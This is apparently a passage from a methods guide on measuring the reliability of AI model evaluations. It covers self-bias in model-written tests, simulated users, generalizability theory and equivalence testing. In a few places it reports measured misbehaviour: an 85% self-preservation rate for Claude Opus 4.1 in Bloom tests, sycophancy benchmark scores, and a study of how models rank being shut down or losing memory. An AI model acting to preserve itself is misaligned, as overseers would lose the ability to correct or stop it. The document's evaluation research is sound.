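Gupta and colleagues classified questions as opinion, policy or cultural, and found few cultural ones from any model or setting. Because all four generators had this gap, comparing scores on their question sets would not have revealed it. The researchers noticed it only because they compared the questions with a list of what the test should contain.

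The model that plays the user can matter as much as the one that writes the scenarios. In another experiment, four rollout models acted out the same scenarios, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the judge. One of the traits was "increasing pep", where the target becomes more enthusiastic as the conversation goes on. With GPT-5 as the simulated user, the model instructed to show this trait scored only about one point higher than the ordinary model on the ten-point scale. With the other rollout models, the gap was about six points. Because the trait had been planted, the small gap means that GPT-5 failed to bring it out. If nobody had planted the trait, an evaluator could not tell whether the simulated user had failed to bring it out or the target was well-behaved.

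The evaluator model's settings can also change how the target models rank. Gupta and colleagues ranked four Claude models on self-preferential bias under different settings and measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical. W was 0.66 across different numbers of examples, 0.63 across conversation lengths and 0.38 across levels of reasoning effort. Four random rankings would give 0.25 on average, so 0.38 is weak evidence of agreement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the least bias under almost every setting, but the order of the other three changed considerably with reasoning effort.

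### Simulated users that adapt

A simulated user reads each reply before writing the next message, so two targets that start from the same scenario receive different queries from the second turn on. For example, one target may refuse at once and face four more attempts at persuasion, while another asks a question and gets a friendly explanation. The difference between their scores then reflects both their own behaviour and how the simulated user happened to respond to them.

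The stopping rule adds to the problem. Bloom's rollout model can end a conversation when it judges that the behaviour has appeared. In one experiment with conversations of up to 25 turns, it stopped too early in 45% of runs. If this happens more often with some targets than with others, those targets get fewer chances to show the behaviour.

Adaptive conversations also tend to vary more when repeated. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, reports three runs for each model. The median standard deviation was 1.2 points on general tasks and systematically higher on tasks with several turns of conversation, which is consistent with the randomness of the simulated users.

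If a test has only one turn, Bloom can send every target exactly the same text. This makes comparisons cleaner but cannot reveal behaviour that develops over a conversation. A fixed script could cover several turns, though its later messages may make no sense after an unexpected reply. If the simulated user adapts to each target's replies, the evaluator can at least keep the scenarios fixed, run each several times with every target, and check whether the number of turns and the pressure from the user were similar across targets.

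### Tests that favour their authors

In the Bloom benchmark, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote the tests and was also one of the 16 models tested. Claude models had the lowest rates overall. They may well have behaved best, but a test could also favour the model that wrote it, or related models. Writing the tests did not guarantee a good result, since Claude Opus 4.1 had a self-preservation rate of 85%.

Self-bias is the advantage a model has on tests it wrote itself. It is hard to detect from a single score, since a strong model or an easy test can also produce a high one. Researchers can separate these explanations with a crossed design, in which several models each write a test and all of them take every test. The table gives invented accuracies for three models that each gain six points on their own test.

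| Target | Test by A | Test by B | Test by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 86% | 70% | 85% |
| B | 70% | 66% | 75% |
| C | 60% | 50% | 71% |

Model B's test can favor B even though B scores lower on it, on average, than on either of the other models' tests, because B's test is hard for every model. This self-bias appears in the gaps between models' scores. A leads B by 16 points on A's test, 4 on B's test and 10 on C's neutral test. The average self-bias of A and B is half the difference between the first two gaps, (16 − 4) / 2 = 6 points.

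The same reasoning applies to models used as judges. *Play Favorites* (2025) warns that a judge may give its own answers higher marks because they are better, so an evaluator needs a separate measure of quality before calling the difference a bias. A crossed design that includes several models from the same developer can also show whether tests favour models from the author's family. *BenchBench* (2026), a study of how well language models design benchmarks, uses such a design to look for both kinds of bias.

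#### Self-bias in tests with answer keys

In *SILENCER*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models each write a test and then take all seven tests. To compare tests of different difficulty, they divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models. A model's self-bias is its ratio on its own test minus its ratio on a test written by people. For example, suppose the reference average is 60% on both tests. A model that scores 66% on the human test and 72% on its own has ratios of 1.10 and 1.20, so its self-bias is 0.10.

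The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If average accuracy were 60%, these would be advantages of about 6 and 3.5 percentage points. The seven models in this experiment were also the reference group, so their ratios on every test average exactly 1. Any advantage for the model that wrote the test therefore lowers the average ratio of the other six, by about 0.017 in mathematics.

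The definition uses the human test as a neutral comparison, but that test may not be neutral. Some models appeared to do badly on almost every generated test, and Yuan and colleagues traced this to training data that contained questions from the human test. This inflated the models' scores on the human test, which made their results on the generated tests look too low by comparison.

Yuan and colleagues tested three possible causes by changing one part of the test at a time.

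| Cause | How they isolated it | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar style | The model rewords questions written by people | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Favourable choice of questions | The model writes questions, and another model rewords and answers them | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Errors in the answer key | The model writes the answer key for human questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |

The answer key mattered most. A model that gets a question wrong while writing the key often makes the same mistake when taking the test and receives a point for it, while a model that answers correctly loses a point. The three effects add up to more than the total, so they must overlap, but even the smallest is in the expected direction. The estimate for the second cause is less certain because the experiment used OpenAI's o3-mini in place of human annotators.

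#### Self-bias in tests with a model as judge

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, studied translation, where many answers are acceptable. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of four languages, including Bemba and Aymara, and all three translated them into English. When the model that wrote the texts also judged the translations, it always ranked itself first. Models gave themselves average ranks between 1.12 and 1.22, and gave the other two average ranks between 1.46 and 1.78.

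Xu and colleagues define self-bias as a model's average rank on its own test minus its average rank on the tests written by the other two models, so a negative value means the model ranks better on its own test. They also scored the results with an independent translation metric to separate the effect of writing the test from the effect of judging the results.

| Role of the model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
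|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the texts only | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Writes the texts and judges the translations | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

Writing the texts gave each model some advantage, and judging increased it for all three. For Claude Opus 4, most of the advantage came from judging.

One cause is that models avoid writing text they cannot translate. Their later translations were better when they had written a reference translation along with the text than when they had written the text alone. Another likely cause is repetition. In Bemba and Aymara, each model's texts resembled each other more than they resembled the other models' texts, even on different topics. Short phrases repeated in a loop in 22% of Gemini's texts and 6% of GPT-4.1's, and models translated their own looping texts better than the other models did. Claude's texts had no loops, which fits its small advantage from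 writing but does not explain its large advantage from judging.

Self-bias was much weaker when the models translated from English, in which all three write varied text. Xu and colleagues report the same pattern for general chatbot requests, where self-bias was close to zero in English and Korean. GPT-4.1 was an exception, with a self-bias of about −0.2 in English, Korean and Bemba.

These figures compare each model with only two others. If those two favour themselves, they will rank the third model too low, and it will seem to favour itself even if its own test is fair. The independent metric removes the bias in judging but not this effect, because the other two models still wrote the texts. Comparing each model with a human ranking would avoid this problem.

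### Ways to reduce self-bias

Yuan and colleagues tried to correct the individual queries before combining tests written by several models. The models shared their lists of topics, reworded each other's questions and checked the answer keys against each other's answers. The next experiment used a larger reference group, so its starting values differ slightly from those above.

| Version of the test | Mathematics | Language understanding | Common sense |
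|---|---|---|---|
| One author, no corrections | 0.121 | 0.080 | 0.110 |
| One author, with all three corrections | 0.100 | 0.052 | 0.093 |
| Several authors in equal shares, with corrections | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.018 |
| Several authors in weighted shares, with corrections | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Using several models as authors reduced self-bias far more than correcting the queries did. Much of the reduction came from dilution, because each model wrote only a fraction of the queries instead of all of them. When authors contributed equal shares, the average self-bias fell from 0.031 with three authors to 0.008 with seven. Making the test up to four times larger without adding authors left it at 0.021.

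The weighted version gives larger shares to authors whose tests rank the models much as the combined test does. This weighting reduced self-bias further. Across all the experiments, the full method raised the average correlation with human-written tests from 0.66 to 0.83. But if most of the authors share a mistake, an author that avoids it will get a smaller share.

Xu and colleagues reduced the advantage a model gets from writing the texts by selecting more varied ones. From each model's 200 texts, they chose the 50 that were least like the rest and compared them with the 50 that were most alike. Self-bias was weaker with the varied texts for all three models, and for Claude Opus 4 it disappeared. When the model that wrote the texts also judged, the effect was not significant for GPT-4.1, so selection cannot replace an independent judge. The three models largely agreed in their rankings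 of weaker open models, except that GPT-4.1 ranked Qwen3-32B lower than the other two did. Self-bias matters most when the models being compared are about equally good.

Neither study covers tests of safety behaviour. Bloom's tests have no answer key, so they cannot contain the largest error that Yuan and colleagues found, but a judge that misses the same things as the target could have a similar effect. To check whether scores depend on which model wrote the queries, an evaluator could have three models write two sets each, then test all three on every set. A fourth model, from another developer, would play the user and judge every conversation. Comparing the two sets from each model would show how much scores vary when the writer stays the same.

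Detecting self-bias takes many queries. With two sets of 100 and an elicitation rate near 30%, the estimated average self-bias of two models has a standard error of 3.2 points, so an evaluator would probably miss a self-bias of five points. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 660 independent queries for each combination of author and target. Somewhat fewer are enough if all the targets get the same scenarios, because part of the variation in difficulty cancels out.

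## Whether comparisons between models survive a new query set

A query set can favour one model over another even if neither wrote it. Suppose model A scores 70% on a query set and model B scores 60%. If they score 64% and 54% on a regenerated set, the new set is six points harder for both, and A's lead is still 10 points. If they instead score 60% and 64%, the order reverses because the new set is harder for A and easier for B, which is called a model-by-set interaction.

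A query set can be good enough for ranking models and still give misleading absolute scores. If a new set changes the difficulty equally for models A and B, a developer choosing between them can ignore the change. But the change also shifts A's rate of harmful advice, which matters to a regulator who wants to know whether that rate is under 5%.

### What shared queries remove from the gap

The result of one model on one query can be written as a sum:

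result = overall average + model effect + query effect + interaction of model and query.

The query effect is the same for every model that answers the query. When A and B answer the same n queries, subtracting B's score from A's removes all the query effects, whether the set is easy or hard. The interactions remain, because a query that suits A better than B adds to A's lead. If σ²_mq is the variance of the interactions, including the models' random answers, the variance of the gap is

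2σ²_mq / n.

If models A and B answered different queries, the gap between their scores would partly reflect the difference in difficulty between the two sets. With scores of 70% and 60% on separate sets of 100 queries, the standard error of the gap would be 6.7 points. If both models answer the same 100 queries and their per-query results have a correlation of 0.4, the standard error falls to 5.2 points.

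Some interaction always appears by chance, since each set contains a different mix of queries that suit A and queries that suit B. To test whether the interaction is larger than chance would explain, the evaluator can subtract B's result from A's on every query and compare the average difference between sets. In the example, A went from leading by 10 points to trailing by 4. With 100 queries per set and the same correlation of 0.4, this 14-point change has a standard error of 7.4 points and a p-value of 0.06, so even this reversal could be due to chance. With 500 queries per set, the p-value would be below 0.001.

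The gap between two models can change even when the new set favors neither. Suppose harder queries halve every model's odds of a correct answer. A model at 95% falls to about 90%, while a model at 60% falls to 43%, so the gap grows from 35 points to 48. The evaluator can avoid this problem by comparing log-odds, as a mixed model does. A uniform change in difficulty cannot reverse the models' order on either scale.

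### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory summarizes how well comparisons hold up across many models and several query sets. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in a 1972 book on behavioural measurement, where the objects of measurement were usually people rather than models, as they usually are in an AI evaluation. The theory splits the variance of the scores among the models, the facets (conditions that could have been different, such as the queries, the judges or the query sets) and their interactions.

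Here are invented scores for four models on three regenerated sets.

| Model | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 64 | 64 | 66 |
| B | 62 | 54 | 64 | 60 |
| C | 59 | 48 | 49 | 52 |
| D | 49 | 46 | 43 | 46 |
| Average | 60 | 53 | 55 | 56 |

Without an interaction, each score would equal the model's average plus the difference between the set's average and the overall average of 56. Model B would score 59 on the third set, but it scored 64, a deviation of 5. The squares of all 12 deviations add up to 68. Dividing by (4 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 6 gives an interaction variance of 11.3.

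The variance of the four model averages is 77.3. Each average covers only three sets, so part of this variance comes from the interaction. The evaluator subtracts that part, 11.3 / 3, and gets a model variance of 73.6. Likewise, the variance of the three set averages is 13, and subtracting 11.3 / 4 leaves a set variance of 10.2.

The generalizability coefficient for ranking is

model variance / (model variance + interaction variance / number of sets).

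For a single set, it is 73.6 / (73.6 + 11.3), or 0.87. A value of 1 would mean that a new set never changes the gaps between models. The coefficient for absolute scores is stricter, because it also counts differences in difficulty as error:

model variance / (model variance + interaction variance / number of sets + set variance / number of sets).

This gives 73.6 / (73.6 + 11.3 + 10.2), or 0.77.

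The same formulas predict the reliability of evaluations that nobody has run yet, a planning step called a decision study, or D-study. Averaging over three sets should raise the ranking coefficient to 0.95 and the absolute coefficient to 0.91.

With 100 queries per set and the correlation assumed above, chance alone would produce an interaction variance of about 14, so the observed 11.3 does not show that the sets favour particular models. If chance explains all of the variance, larger sets would reduce the error in model comparisons as effectively as more sets. If the variance were well above 14, part of it would come from differences between the sets, and adding queries to the same set would not reduce that part.

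### When the judge limits the ranking

If judges mark the replies, each interaction with the model becomes a separate source of error in the ranking. For Q queries and J judges, with every judge marking each reply once, the error is

model-by-query variance / Q + model-by-judge variance / J + remaining variance / (Q × J).

Only more judges reduce the middle term, since a judge who likes long replies, for example, gives an advantage to talkative models on every query. With one judge and unlimited queries, the ranking coefficient can rise no higher than

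model variance / (model variance + model-by-judge variance).

Anand (2026) measured this ceiling in *Ask Which, Not How Good* with about 350,000 judgments. Nine LLM judges each scored the replies of 42 systems (14 models with three prompt configurations each) three times on a scale from 0 to 5. The queries came from several existing benchmarks. On the MT-Bench queries, the variance was 0.044 between systems and 0.286 for the system-query interaction. The published coefficients imply a variance of about 0.029 for the system-judge interaction and about 0.37 for the rest. These values give the following coefficients for one run per judge.

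| Queries | Judges | Judgments per system | Ranking coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 0.46 |
| 80 | 1 | 80 | 0.54 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 0.59 |
| Unlimited | 1 | Unlimited | 0.60 |
| 80 | 5 | 400 | 0.81 |

Five judges on 80 queries give a much more reliable ranking than one judge on 400, for the same number of judgments. According to Anand, the best way to allocate 360 judgments per system on MT-Bench is to have each of six judges rate the same 60 queries once.

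The ceiling depends on the pool of judges. Anand's nine included a deliberately weak judge and an outdated one. With only the six current judges, the ceiling on MT-Bench rises from 0.60 to 0.80, and on the other three query sets it lies between 0.83 and 0.93. The ceiling also depends on the marking instructions. On matched material, replacing Anand's general instructions with MT-Bench's own, which use a 1-to-10 scale and supply some reference answers, raised the ceiling from 0.62 to 0.80.

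In a smaller experiment with 11 systems and four judges, the judges only had to say which of two replies was better, and the ceiling rose to 0.986, almost 1. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its reply came first, so the judges have to see each pair in both orders.

Comparing regenerated sets cannot reveal the model-by-judge interaction if the same judge marks them all.

### When the queries limit the ranking

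The choice of queries matters most on tests with an answer key, which need no judge. Differences between questions dominated Messing's results for MMLU, but they mostly cancel when models answer the same questions. The interaction between questions and models does not cancel, and it made up 10.5% of the variance of the average score. It matters more for the gap between two particular models, because the average covers several models, whose interactions partly offset each other.

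Messing also tested whether the planning step saves money. A pilot with 30 MMLU questions was enough to decide how to spend the rest of the budget. The plan was to add the other 170 available questions first, then new wordings of the same questions. Asking each question three times in the same words instead gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large for the same number of calls. The advice for the safety benchmark AILuminate was different because its judges disagree so much. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A design with five wordings and eight repeats would cost 120 times as much as the original and reduce the standard error by only another 5%.

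Such a plan works only if the pilot includes real repeats. In Anand's experiment, the service that passed queries to the judges initially answered 99.8% of the repeats with a stored copy of the earlier reply. An evaluator who overlooked this would have concluded that the judges were perfectly consistent.

### Conditions that change the order of the models

Adding queries also doesn't help when a ranking depends on other fixed conditions of the test. For AI agents, one such condition is the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and turns its replies into actions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 30,859 attempts at tasks from 22 agent benchmarks and calculated separate coefficients for ranking the underlying models and for ranking complete systems, each a model with its scaffold.

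The coefficients for complete systems were between 0.935 and 0.994, but those for models ranged from 0.148 to 0.841. The models' coefficients were lower because they treat a model's unusually good performance with one scaffold as error, since it doesn't show which model is better in general. The coefficients for complete systems treat it as a real advantage, because someone who deploys that pair will benefit from it. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised the models' coefficients by at most 0.097.

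These estimates are uncertain because the main leaderboard in the analysis uses only two or three scaffolds per benchmark. Hardy and colleagues say this is too few to estimate all the scaffold effects precisely within a single benchmark, so they also analysed nine benchmarks together.

Using several benchmarks helped much more than adding tasks to one. For a ranking across many kinds of agent task, spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks raised the projected coefficient from 0.44 to 0.75. The same mathematics applies to query sets from different generators. With S sets of Q queries each, the error in the ranking is

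model-by-set variance / S + model-by-query variance / (S × Q).

Suppose the standard deviation is 5 points for the models' true averages and 3 points for the model-by-set interaction, and chance adds a variance of 14 when there are 100 queries. The table compares ways to divide the queries.

| Design | Total queries | Ranking coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| One set of 100 | 100 | 0.52 |
| One set of 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.71 |
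| Ten sets of 100, each from a different generator | 1,000 | 0.92 |

The advantage of ten sets disappears if the model-by-set variance is zero. It also shrinks if the generators have similar biases, because their sets then favour the same models.

#### Opposite effects on the same queries

An average over models can hide a strong interaction between the model and the test setup. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and with three scaffolds. One scaffold, map-reduce, splits a task into parts, has the model work on each separately, and combines the results. On the same sycophancy queries, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 points.

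The choice of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variance in all the results, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. But the 0.5% covers only each scaffold's average effect, in which increases and decreases in scores cancel out. An evaluator who looked only at average effects could conclude that the scaffold hardly matters, even though it changed the gap between these two models by 35.6 points.

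Part of the explanation is that splitting up the task often removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions, so the model answered them as open questions. A regenerated query set can change in the same way if the generator starts writing a different type of question.

Gringras also calculated how reliably a combined score from the four benchmarks compares the models' safety. The coefficient was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. Six models and four benchmarks are too few to tell whether the combined score is useless or quite reliable. This is a good reason not to base a decision on that score, but it is not evidence that the models are equally safe.

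#### Five ways to ask about preferences

An evaluation can also measure how each model ranks a set of outcomes, rather than give each model a single score. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) studied how models rank 15 outcomes, such as being shut down or losing their memory between conversations. Eight models answered through five instruments, or ways of asking, with five repeats. In one instrument, for example, models chose between two outcomes, and in another they said how much of one outcome they would trade for another.

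Most differences between the models' preferences did not persist when the query set changed. Of the variance in preferences between models, 87.6% depended on the query set and only 12.4% was common to all five query sets. In data simulated with no query-set effect, the share that depended on the query set was below 36.5% in 95% of cases.

The ranking of the outcomes had a coefficient of 0.348 when averaged over the five instruments. By the planning formula, a single instrument would give about 0.10, and Hung estimates that reaching 0.80 would take about 38 instruments. Rephrasing the questions within one instrument would not reveal how much the ranking depends on the instrument.

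The main analysis covers only five of the eight models because the other three, including Claude, gave too few usable answers. Models that refuse to answer may differ from the rest. Leaving out any one instrument or any one of the five models did not change the conclusion, since the share that depended on the instrument stayed between 78% and 93%.

### Rankings on regenerated sets

*DERELAB*, a test of reasoning with exceptions, uses a program to generate new query sets. Across 20 draws, each with 30 conversations for each of two tasks, the intraclass correlation was 0.949. This corresponds to a generalizability coefficient for absolute scores on a single set. The calculation uses 16 averages, one for each of the eight models on each task, so it also counts differences between the two tasks as signal. The correlation for each task alone, estimated from the averages and standard deviations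 in *DERELAB*, is about 0.96 for default reasoning, where a general rule holds unless an exception applies, and 0.89 for inheritance, where members of a category take on its properties.

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, regenerated parts of GIFT-Eval, a benchmark for models that forecast data such as electricity use. Their program takes real data series and strengthens a pattern in them, for example by making a rising trend 1.25 to 3 times as steep. They ran it with ten random seeds for each of three forecast lengths.

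For short forecasts, the rankings from two seeds had an average Spearman rank correlation of 0.987. For medium and long forecasts, the rankings never changed. The average forecast errors were also stable, with a standard deviation below 0.6% of the mean.

Such close agreement is less surprising because all ten versions start from the same benchmark data, and the seed mainly determines how strongly the program alters that data. The refresh is therefore like putting new numbers into existing templates, and a test with data from other sources could still favour different models.

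A rank correlation also changes little when the top models change order. Among seven models, swapping the first and second lowers Spearman's correlation from 1 to only 0.96. On the short forecasts, two of the seven forecasting models, TimesFM 3.0 and Toto 2.0, had the same average error of 1.29, with a standard deviation of 0.004. Their order could easily change from one seed to the next while the correlation for the whole list stayed close to 1.

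### Why close models need a separate check

All these coefficients compare error with the differences between models, so adding a very weak model to the test can raise them without making any score more precise. Suppose the error in each model's score has a standard deviation of 3 points. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the coefficient is 225 / (225 + 9), or 0.96. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, it is 4 / (4 + 9), or 0.31.

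The same thing happens in *DERELAB*. On the inheritance task, average accuracy ranges from 66.5% for Llama-3.1-8B to 93.2% for Gemma-4-31B, and five of the eight models lie between 89% and 93%. The estimated intraclass correlation is 0.89 for all eight models but only about 0.17 for these five. It drops because the five are too similar for a set of 30 conversations to separate, not because the test is noisier for them.

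GPT-5.1, for example, averages 92.1%, about one point less than Gemma-4-31B, and each score has a standard deviation of about 3 points between draws. If the two scores vary independently, GPT-5.1 should score higher on about 41% of new sets. If they have a correlation of 0.5 because some sets are harder for both models, the share should be about 37%.

Anand found a similar effect when he restricted the comparison to ten leading models. The share of the variance that came from differences between models fell from 4.5% to 2.8% on the MT-Bench queries. On a set of queries chosen because they separated a wider range of models well, it fell from 16.6% to 1.9%. Adjacent models in the top ten were about 0.01 points apart on the five-point scale, and one judge would put them in the wrong order 45% to 49% of the time.

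For two close models, the size of the error is more informative than a coefficient. Anand uses the minimum detectable difference,

1.96 × √(2 × error variance in the ranking),

which does not contain the variance between models. A gap has to be at least this large to be significant at the 5% level. With one judge and 80 MT-Bench queries, it is 0.54 points. Anand collected 17 improvements on MT-Bench from published papers, with a median of 0.17 points on the same scale, and all of them were smaller than this.

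Some of the 17 improvements may still be real. The formula uses the average interaction among 42 quite different systems, but many papers compare a model with a modified version of itself. Two such versions probably do badly on the same queries and appeal to the same judges, so the gap between them would vary less than the formula predicts. But the threshold is too optimistic in another respect, because a true difference of exactly 0.54 points would be significant only about half the time. The true difference would have to be about 0.77 points to have an 80% chance of being detected.

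The most direct check is to compare the two models' scores on each regenerated set. In the invented example with four models, the ranking coefficient for three sets was 0.95, mainly because models A and D were 20 points apart. But model A's lead over model B was 8, 10 and 0 points, an average of 6 with a standard error of 3.1. With only three sets, the p-value is 0.19. If each set has 100 queries and the evaluator treats all 300 as one sample, the p-value falls to about 0.05, but this assumes that no set as a whole favours either model.

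## Setting a tolerance for differences between sets

A significance test can show that two query sets differ by more than chance, but not whether the difference matters. With enough queries, even a half-point difference becomes statistically significant, while with 100 queries per set, a ten-point difference may not be. The evaluator also needs a tolerance, the largest difference between sets that she will accept, and she should base it on how the score will be used.

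### Starting from the decision

Suppose a company will release a model only if it agrees with mistaken users on at most 20% of queries. An evaluator tests two models on the same five regenerated sets and gets these rates.

| Model | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 | Set 5 | Average | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8% | 11% | 9% | 13% | 9% | 10% | 2 |
| Y | 17% | 20% | 18% | 22% | 18% | 19% | 2 |

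The spread is the same for both models, but it could change only the decision about model Y. Model X is so far below the limit that no plausible new set would change its result. Model Y passes on every set except set 4. If its scores on further sets follow a normal distribution with the same average and standard deviation, it will fail on about 31% of them, so its release depends on which set the evaluator uses.

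The evaluator should fix the tolerance before she knows the scores, so she cannot choose a wide one for model X and a narrow one for model Y. She can instead base it on a buffer between the passing score and the real limit. If the limit is 20% and the company requires a score of 15% or less on the test, a model that passes will stay within the limit on any other set whose rate is up to five points higher, so the tolerance is five points. A wider buffer means the company holds back more models that were good enough, while a narrower one means the sets must agree more closely, which takes more queries.

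The same reasoning works for a choice between two models. Suppose a hospital would pay for the more expensive model only if it is at least five points more accurate and, to be safe, requires a ten-point lead on the test. The tolerance is again five points, but it applies to the change in the lead from one set of queries to another.

Percentage points are a poor unit for rare behaviour. If a model gives dangerous advice in 0.1% of conversations on one set and 0.2% on another, the sets agree within a tolerance of one percentage point. Over a million conversations, though, those rates would produce 1,000 and 2,000 dangerous replies. It makes more sense to limit the ratio, for example by requiring that neither rate be more than twice the other. To show that two sets meet this limit, the evaluator needs at least 12 dangerous replies in each, which takes about 12,000 queries per set at a rate of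 0.1%.

Drug regulators count two versions of a drug as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of their average levels lies between 0.80 and 1.25 (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026, *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*).

### Testing whether sets agree closely enough

An ordinary significance test assumes that two sets have the same true rate, so a non-significant result is only weak evidence that they do. According to Tomek and colleagues, reporting such a result as "no difference" is one of the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature.

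Unlike an ordinary significance test, an equivalence test assumes that the true rates differ by at least the tolerance, and the sets count as agreeing only if the data make this implausible. The usual procedure, two one-sided tests (TOST), tests separately for a difference that is too large in either direction. With both tests at the 5% level, the sets pass if the whole 90% confidence interval for their difference lies inside the tolerance. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error at its own end.

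For two sets of n independent queries with rates near p, the interval extends

1.645 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

on either side of the observed difference. At a rate of 30% and a tolerance of five points, each set needs about 455 queries to pass even if the two observed scores coincide. With fewer queries, no result could show that the sets agree.

Observed scores rarely coincide, so the evaluator should plan for larger sets. Lakens (2017) gives a formula in *Equivalence Tests* for the sample size needed when the true difference is zero. For an 80% chance of passing, it becomes

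n = 2p(1 − p) × (1.645 + 1.282)² / tolerance².

The 1.282 leaves a 10% chance in each direction that the observed difference will be too large. With the same rate and tolerance, the result is about 1,440 queries per set.

| Tolerance at a rate of 30% (points) | Queries per set if the observed scores coincide | Queries per set for an 80% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 114 | 360 |
| 5 | 455 | 1,440 |
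| 3 | 1,260 | 4,000 |
| 2 | 2,840 | 9,000 |
| 1 | 11,400 | 36,000 |

Even these numbers are optimistic if the sets differ slightly. With 1,440 queries each, two sets whose true rates differ by two points will pass only about 54% of the time, although that difference is well within the five-point tolerance. If the true difference is exactly five points, they will pass 5% of the time.

An evaluator can run both kinds of test on the same data, which gives one of the four outcomes that Lakens describes. The table illustrates them with a tolerance of five points.

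| Queries per set | Rates | 90% interval for the difference (points) | Significant difference? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% and 33% | −7.8 to 13.8 | No | Unclear, the sets are too small |
| 2,000 | 30% and 31% | −1.4 to 3.4 | No | The sets agree |
| 10,000 | 30% and 32% | 0.9 to 3.1 | Yes | The sets differ, but not enough to matter |
| 2,000 | 30% and 38% | 5.5 to 10.5 | Yes | The sets differ by more than the tolerance |

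An evaluator who looked only for significant differences would treat the results in the top two rows alike and reject the sets in the third.

If the tolerance applies to one model's lead over another, the interval must be for the change in that lead between sets. If the models have accuracies of 70% and 60%, and their results on the same queries have a correlation of 0.4, each set needs about 590 queries to pass with a tolerance of five points, even if the lead does not change.

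Sometimes only one direction matters. A developer who has already released a model may want to know only whether the model's rate of harmful advice could be more than five points higher on a new set than on the old one. A single one-sided test is then enough, and the number of queries needed for an 80% chance of passing falls from 1,440 to about 1,040. Lakens also allows the bounds to differ by direction, such as a rise of three points and a drop of ten.

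Comparing several sets is harder because every pair must pass before the evaluator can claim that the sets agree, and five sets form ten pairs. She does not need to correct for multiple tests, because a single failure rules out the claim. But even if all five sets have the same true rate, all ten pairs will pass only about 30% of the time with 1,440 queries per set. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 2,400 queries per set.

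Limiting how much scores vary across future sets requires a different calculation. To be 95% confident that the standard deviation of set scores is below five points, an evaluator with five sets must observe a standard deviation below 2.1 points. With 20 sets, up to 3.6 points is enough.

### Why the tolerance comes before the scores

An evaluator who chooses the tolerance after scoring can always make two sets agree by picking one just wide enough to contain the interval. For results that were not significant, *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, a 2026 study of AI judges, reports the smallest tolerance each would have satisfied, but presents these figures only as limits on how large the effects could be. For one replication with 33 observations, the limit was 0.43 standard deviations, which the study treats as inconclusive. An evaluator who has already scored her sets without setting a tolerance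 can also report this limit and let readers compare it with their own needs.

The choice of tolerance can change the result considerably. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) checked how many of six pairs of language models had similar enough average and extreme scores for a further comparison. One pair qualified under the tolerances fixed in advance, none qualified when the tolerances were halved, and three qualified when they were doubled. The study's main negative finding stayed the same in all three cases, but a claim about which models were equivalent would have changed.

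Reporting results at other tolerances is useful as long as one tolerance remains the main one. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) set a tolerance of five percentage points in advance for comparing eight models with each other, and repeated the tests at three and seven. A result that holds at three points will also satisfy a reader who would have chosen five.

A tolerance can be fixed in advance and still be badly chosen. For a comparison of translation quality, *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) set the tolerance at three points on a 100-point scale because this was about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores and smaller than the typical disagreement between annotators. These reasons show that three points is small compared with other variation, but not that a three-point difference would leave a user's choice of translation system unchanged.

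*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) sets its tolerance by multiplying the variability among human annotators by a fraction, which makes the test stricter or more lenient. This is sensible if the aim is to replace one annotator with a machine, since nobody can expect the machine to agree with people better than they agree with each other. For query sets, a similar rule would base the tolerance on the usual differences between runs of the generator, so a more erratic generator would make the test easier to pass.

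A tolerance set in standard deviations can allow surprisingly large differences. *An item sorting heuristic to derive equivalent parallel test versions* accepted four versions of a test as parallel because their average response times differed by less than 0.6 standard deviations. If 30% of yes-or-no results are yes, the standard deviation of a single result is 46 percentage points, so the same rule would accept two query sets with true rates 27 points apart. Even 0.2 standard deviations, which researchers conventionally call a small effect, is nine points.

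Lakens recommends that psychologists with no theoretical or practical basis for a tolerance use the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. With two sets of 100 queries and a rate of 30%, this would be about 19 percentage points. He accepts that very wide bounds mainly show how uninformative the data are. This fallback therefore makes the limits of a small study clear, but an AI evaluator usually knows what the score is for and can choose a better tolerance. She might, for instance, ask the people who will use the score how large a difference would change their minds. Doctors have a similar standard for back pain. According to *Making 'null effects' informative*, a difference of 9 mm on a 100 mm pain scale is the point at which patients report feeling slightly better rather than the same.

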